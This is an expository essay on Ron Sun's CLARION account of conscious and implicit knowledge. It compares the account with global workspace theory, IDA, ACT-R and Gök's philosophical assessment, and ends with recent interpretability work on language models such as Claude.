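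The computer model PARSER shows how learning could work without unconscious knowledge. The model receives an artificial language as an unbroken stream of syllables and at first divides it into random chunks. Chunks that recur grow stronger, and the rest fade. True words recur more often than accidental combinations of syllables, so the model eventually divides the stream into words without calculating any statistics about the language. A listener could be conscious of every chunk the model forms along the way.

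They treat artificial grammars similarly. Psychologists first thought people unconsciously worked out the hidden rules. Later studies found that people had learned short fragments of the letter strings, and were aware of the fragments when researchers asked about those instead of the rules.

In his commentary, Sun accused Perruchet and Vinter of making their case by definition, broadening what counts as conscious and reducing the cognitive unconscious to the unconscious abstraction of rules. He argued that memory for particular cases and learning by association can also be unconscious, and that their own explanations depend heavily on both. He accepted that conscious fragments might explain much of artificial grammar learning, but objected to building a theory of the whole mind on that result.

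Perruchet and Vinter replied that Sun needs an unconscious level only because he starts from the idea that consciousness gives access to something, which means there must be something to access. They admitted that their position was speculative and defended it as a bet that might lead to new research.

This dispute is partly about words. Both sides accept that experience leaves lasting unconscious changes that shape later behaviour. Sun calls these changes implicit knowledge, and Perruchet and Vinter call them neural dispositions. The difference matters most for PARSER's weak chunks, which cannot yet affect what the model perceives but do make later learning easier. Two other commentators, Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans, argued that these chunks are in effect unconscious representations. Perruchet and Vinter denied this, but conceded that their position on this question was not yet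 clear. The objection is probably the most damaging one against them, because Sun's bottom level plays a similar role to the weak chunks.

### Measuring what learners are aware of

To show that people have implicit knowledge, researchers need learners who perform above chance but are unaware of what they have learned. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* describes the usual tests of awareness. Experimenters ask learners afterwards to describe any pattern they noticed, or check whether learners score above chance on answers they call guesses or whether their confidence is related to their accuracy.

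Much of the current dispute is about how far to trust tests of awareness. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* cites a review of 18 experiments in which the reliability of the awareness measure exceeded 0.7 in only four and was negative or close to zero in nine. A measure is reliable to the extent that it would rank people in the same order if they took it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group averages 60% on an awareness test where guessing gives 50%, and that one learner scores exactly 50%. If the reliability is 0.7, the best estimate of that learner's true level is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53%. If the reliability is zero, the best estimate is the group average, 60%. An experimenter who calls the low scorers unaware has then mostly picked people who were unlucky on the test. *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*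 (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about studies that flash words too briefly to see, where low reliability or too few trials can make people appear unaware.

Even a good measure of awareness would leave open whether awareness comes before learning. According to *Revisiting Hebb*, a study of how people learn a list that keeps recurring among others, awareness is necessary for learning only if people who never notice the repetition show no learning, and those who do notice it become aware before they improve. In its two data sets, of about 300 people each, the experimenters asked at the end whether people had noticed. The answers help test the first condition but cannot settle the second. Stanley and colleagues found that volunteers' explanations lagged behind their performance. That timing favours Sun's account, provided that the volunteers were not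 aware of useful fragments they failed to mention.

Measuring learning through reaction speed rather than people's judgments avoids some of these problems, but it may not show any learning. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, combined an artificial grammar with a serial reaction task and found no sign of grammar learning in three experiments. Either people had learned little, or reaction times were too crude to detect what they had learned. The first possibility would be awkward for Sun, who relies on artificial grammars as an example of implicit learning.

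If people have a general capacity for implicit learning, those who are good at one implicit task should tend to be good at others. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports mixed evidence for this. Some studies found moderate correlations between implicit tasks and none with working memory or IQ, as one would expect if implicit learning were a separate system, but others found very weak correlations between the tasks. The paper also notes that explicit knowledge often contaminates tasks meant to be implicit. Sun expects this because both levels of CLARION normally learn together, but it means he cannot count on an experiment to isolate the bottom level. His case therefore depends on whether a two-level model predicts people's results better than a single-level model with as many adjustable parameters.

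## How the account relates to global workspace theory and to experience

Global workspace theory, rather than Sun's account, is the best-known computational theory of consciousness. In it, the form of a representation matters much less than how widely it is shared. Baars (1988), in *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, proposed that the mind contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. A content becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache work on a version of the theory for the brain. As they explain it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the broadcast lets processes that normally run separately share their results and combine for tasks that are new to them.

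### One broadcast in IDA

Stan Franklin's program IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) shows how such a broadcast can work. It does the job of a US Navy personnel officer who assigns sailors to new posts, which involves emailing the sailors, searching databases of vacancies and following Navy rules. Baars and Franklin (2003) present it as an implementation of the theory. Small pieces of code called codelets do most of the work, each performing one task independently of the others. Suppose a sailor writes to ask for a post near San Diego. Gök describes a cycle that would run roughly like this:

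1. Some codelets search the message for particular features, such as a place name or a date. Those that succeed activate nodes in a network of concepts, which settles into a state that represents the meaning of the message.
2. Attention codelets look out for anything new. When one finds something, it forms a coalition with the codelets that carry the information. One coalition might form around San Diego and another around the date when the sailor's present post ends.
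3. The coalitions compete. A coalition is stronger the better the input matches what its codelets look for, and a component called the spotlight controller usually picks the strongest.
4. The program broadcasts the winner's content to the whole system.
5. Behaviour codelets, which resemble if-then rules, respond if the content meets their conditions. One might look up vacancies near San Diego while another starts a reply.

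The cycle then begins again. Franklin hypothesises that human thinking runs through similar cycles five to ten times a second.

### Where a content goes and what form it has

If the San Diego coalition wins, its content is conscious in Baars's sense because every process has received it. The date loses and stays unconscious, although the program encodes it in the same way. In Sun's theory, the encoding determines whether content is conscious, a position he restated in *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models* (2025). The word "distributed" can mislead, because Baars calls conscious representations "globally distributed", meaning that they go everywhere, while in Sun's theory distributed representations hold unconscious knowledge.

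The two theories can differ about the same content. A rule at CLARION's top level that is not needed in the current situation is explicit in Sun's theory but, at that moment, unconscious in Baars's. They hardly disagree here, since Sun is classifying knowledge and Baars is explaining what is conscious at a given time. A distributed pattern that reaches every process is harder to reconcile, because Baars would count it as conscious and Sun would count it as implicit.

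Such broadcasts may be rare, because each receiver would have to learn to translate them. Suppose ten processes each have to identify all four animals in the earlier example. If they receive the three-unit distributed pattern, each must learn twelve link strengths to translate it, or 120 in all. If one layer translates the pattern before the broadcast, the system learns only twelve, and every receiver can read the result from single units. This gives a mind with a workspace good reason to broadcast in a readable code. Starting from workspace theory, Dehaene and Naccache similarly argue that high-level conscious processing in humans relies on something close to a language of symbols, which the brain's continuous activity imitates.

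Global workspace theory also includes a factor that Sun's account lacks for explaining cases like the briefly flashed word. Dehaene and Naccache call this factor ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that people consciously see, brain activity suddenly becomes strong, sustained and widespread. After a stimulus too weak to see, the activity stays in specialised circuits and soon dies away. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes has one effect and sometimes the other.

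Sun's account explains the sugar factory task better than workspace theory does. A workspace theorist can say that the volunteer's skill broadcasts its result ("800 workers") but not its workings, because other processes have no access to the inside of the process that contains the skill. This resembles the kind of added barrier that Slusarz and Sun objected to. If the skill consists of link strengths, no barrier is needed, because a network can broadcast its activity but not the strengths of its links.

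Sun began comparing CLARION with other models of consciousness in *Learning, action, and consciousness*. *Computational models of consciousness*, his 2007 chapter with Franklin, looks closely at one two-system model, CLARION, and one single-system model, IDA. IDA is easier to see as having one system than two because its codelets work the same way whether or not their coalition wins, and winning changes only how widely the content is broadcast.

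The theories also differ on what consciousness is for. Sun says it produces synergy between explicit and implicit knowledge. Baars lists several functions, including setting a context, helping the system adapt and learn, and flagging and correcting errors. The two views are compatible, since synergy could be one of the results of a broadcast.

### A workspace for CLARION

The program that crossed the minefield only chose actions. Later versions of CLARION have four subsystems, for action, general knowledge, motivation and metacognition, the last of which monitors and regulates the others. *Xapagy* (2011), which describes a different architecture and compares it with CLARION, notes that each subsystem keeps separate explicit and implicit representations. The list *clarion publications* includes papers by Sun on the motivational representations (2009) and the memory systems (2012).

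CLARION's working memory is the part most like a workspace. Both levels of the program describe things with property-value pairs, such as *colour: red* or *number of doors: 4*. The top level groups these pairs into chunks that stand for whole things, such as a particular car. Rules and networks both place pairs in working memory and take input from it, and the pairs decay unless renewed. Baars and Franklin suggest that a workspace recruits working-memory functions such as mental rehearsal and visual imagery.

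CLARION's working memory has neither a contest with a single winner nor a broadcast. A designer could add both without changing how either level encodes its knowledge. The motivational subsystem could help decide the contest, so that a hungry agent would become conscious of food sooner than of the time. In the combined model, a content would be conscious if it had a readable form and won the contest. Sun would then have to give up the claim that the difference between conscious and unconscious reduces to encoding alone, because encoding would be only a precondition for consciousness.

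### Deriving experience from mechanisms

Coward and Sun required a theory of consciousness to provide a hierarchy of causal descriptions, as well as to sort contents correctly into conscious and unconscious. In *Criteria for an effective theory of consciousness and some preliminary attempts*, they compared this hierarchy to the modular design of electronic systems, which lets engineers change one function without too many side effects on the rest. They reviewed a range of models for their ability to support such a hierarchy, chose two that did well, and compared them in detail.

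In CLARION, deleting a rule at the top level leaves the other rules unchanged, but changing a link strength in the bottom-level network can alter its response to many situations. Sun lists catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, as a known difficulty of neural networks. The top level is therefore closer to the engineers' ideal, but most of the skill is at the bottom level.

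The criterion is well suited to access consciousness. If a speech process in a model can read the model's rules, we can derive that an agent with those rules will be able to state them. Coward and Sun also apply the criterion to phenomenal consciousness, where a theory might explain why someone in pain withdraws a hand and complains. But if Block is right that experience is not functional, a theory could fully meet the criterion and still leave out what the pain is like.

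### Six features of consciousness

Selvi Elif Gök, in the 2009 thesis, tested models against a list that did not come from their developers. Gök compiled it from the philosophers Ned Block, Robert Van Gulick and William Lycan, and checked CLARION, IDA and two others. One was ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's cognitive architecture, in which modules for vision, memory and so on each place a small amount of information in a buffer, where if-then rules can read it. The other was a proposal based on work by Axel Cleeremans, which nobody had yet built as a single program. The verdicts were:

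| Feature | CLARION | IDA | ACT-R | Cleeremans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between conscious and unconscious states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Availability of conscious content to the whole system | No | Yes | Yes | Only in principle |
| Explicit knowledge of one's own conscious states | No | No | No | Yes |
| Qualia, the felt qualities of experience | Attempted | One passing claim, not accepted | No | Attempted |
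| Unity of experience | No | A possible beginning | No | No |
| Subjectivity, or having a point of view | No | No | No | No |

Oddly, ACT-R, whose developers did not set out to model consciousness, has one more clear "yes" than CLARION. Gök relied on published descriptions instead of running the programs, partly because the Navy's code for IDA was not available. Gok and Sayan (2012) later took the same approach in a journal article, *A philosophical assessment of computational models of consciousness*.

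According to Gök, CLARION fails on availability because "conscious thoughts are shared in the same manner as unconscious thoughts". This is a fair description of working memory, which takes pairs from both rules and networks. But the pairs are only the results of each level's processing, and CLARION's procedures can read only the rules, not the network knowledge that also produces pairs. That is a difference in accessibility, or how easily a content can be read, whereas Gök's availability concerns whether the system as a whole can use the content. A content can have either property without the other.

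CLARION has accessibility without availability, because the procedures that read its rules serve learning and the choice of action and do not make each rule available to every subsystem. This is a serious gap if the account is meant to explain what a person is conscious of at a given moment, but less serious if it is meant to explain why people can state only some of what they know.

The verdict on explicit knowledge of one's own states is more debatable. Gök wanted to see mechanisms for using such knowledge, and CLARION does have a metacognitive subsystem and a record of how well each rule has worked. But recording how well a rule has worked is still some way from representing that one is thinking of it. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali came closer with a small network that recognises digits on a grid of twenty dots. A second network receives input from the first network's hidden units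 and learns to reproduce both the grid and the first network's answer. This shows that a system can learn to read its own distributed representations if it has a network trained for the purpose.

### Whether encoding explains experience

Gök reports that CLARION's developers claim the model captures phenomenal consciousness, as well as access consciousness, because its two levels represent things differently. Gök finds this division a plausible structure for explaining qualia, but denies that building it into a program is enough to model them. The division clearly does not account for unity or subjectivity.

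Gök gives little argument for this, but an address book is one example. It has a separate entry for each person, which anyone can read without consulting the others, and it presumably has no experiences. So a readable encoding is not sufficient for experience. Sun could limit his account to the difference between conscious and unconscious knowledge, but then the two levels could not by themselves amount to phenomenal consciousness.

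Sun's division also seems to misclassify some experiences. Most people recognise the smell of coffee at once but can say very little about it beyond its name. By Sun's criterion, knowledge that is so hard to put into words should be implicit, and therefore unconscious, yet the smell is vividly conscious. Perhaps a localist unit for "coffee" accounts for the recognition and a distributed pattern for the detail that people cannot describe, but this would place the detail at the unconscious level, and people experience it too. O'Brien and Opie avoid this difficulty because they allow settled distributed patterns to be experiences.

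Global workspace theory faces the same general objection, because one can ask why a broadcast should feel like anything. Franklin did not claim that IDA models experience, though he once remarked that the broadcast might correspond to phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle to disappear once scientists explain in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information, and they suspect that belief in a missing ingredient is left over from dualism. If they are right, the objection to Sun also loses its force. We would still have to decide which function experience is, and the coffee example would count against a function that depends on how easily a person can state something.

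### Language models between the two levels

In 2024, Sun compared large language models to human intuition and instinct, mainly because people acquire intuition largely through repeated experience, and training gives a model something comparable. A person voicing an intuition also often finds the words one at a time without planning the sentence, much as a model does. Sun wants to place such models within a cognitive architecture, where a symbolic part would do the explicit reasoning and a motivational part would supply goals. The 2025 paper argues more generally for combining symbols with neural networks. These claims are about kinds of processing and how to build better systems, and calling a model's processing implicit does not settle whether the model is conscious.

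Dehaene and Naccache's commentary concerns work by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who searched its language model Claude for representations the model could put into words. They measured how much each internal pattern of activity influenced the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. The patterns they found, which they call the J-space, account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer of the network, but many parts of the network read from them and write to them. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was processing a Spanish text, Claude named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for hello, but kept writing in Spanish. The number of characters in a line, which the model needs to predict line breaks, normally stays outside the J-space and enters it when Claude is asked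 for it.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude has many of the features that theories like theirs treat as signs of some degree of consciousness. They also point to large differences from people, including that Claude has no body, no lasting memories of its conversations and no spontaneous activity between inputs. They wrote the commentary in discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran further tests at their suggestion.

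The Spanish text and the line breaks look much like Sun's explicit and implicit knowledge, though they occur in a kind of network that Sun classes as entirely implicit. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them, which is another parallel with the sugar-factory volunteers. Yet the J-space has no units of its own. Each of its patterns stands for a word but is spread across ordinary units that also carry other information. If the rest of the network can use these patterns as readily as the swapping experiment suggests, accessible knowledge does not need one unit for each item. Sun could accommodate this by requiring an identifiable pattern instead of an identifiable unit, but he would then need a new explanation of why other distributed patterns remain hard to read.
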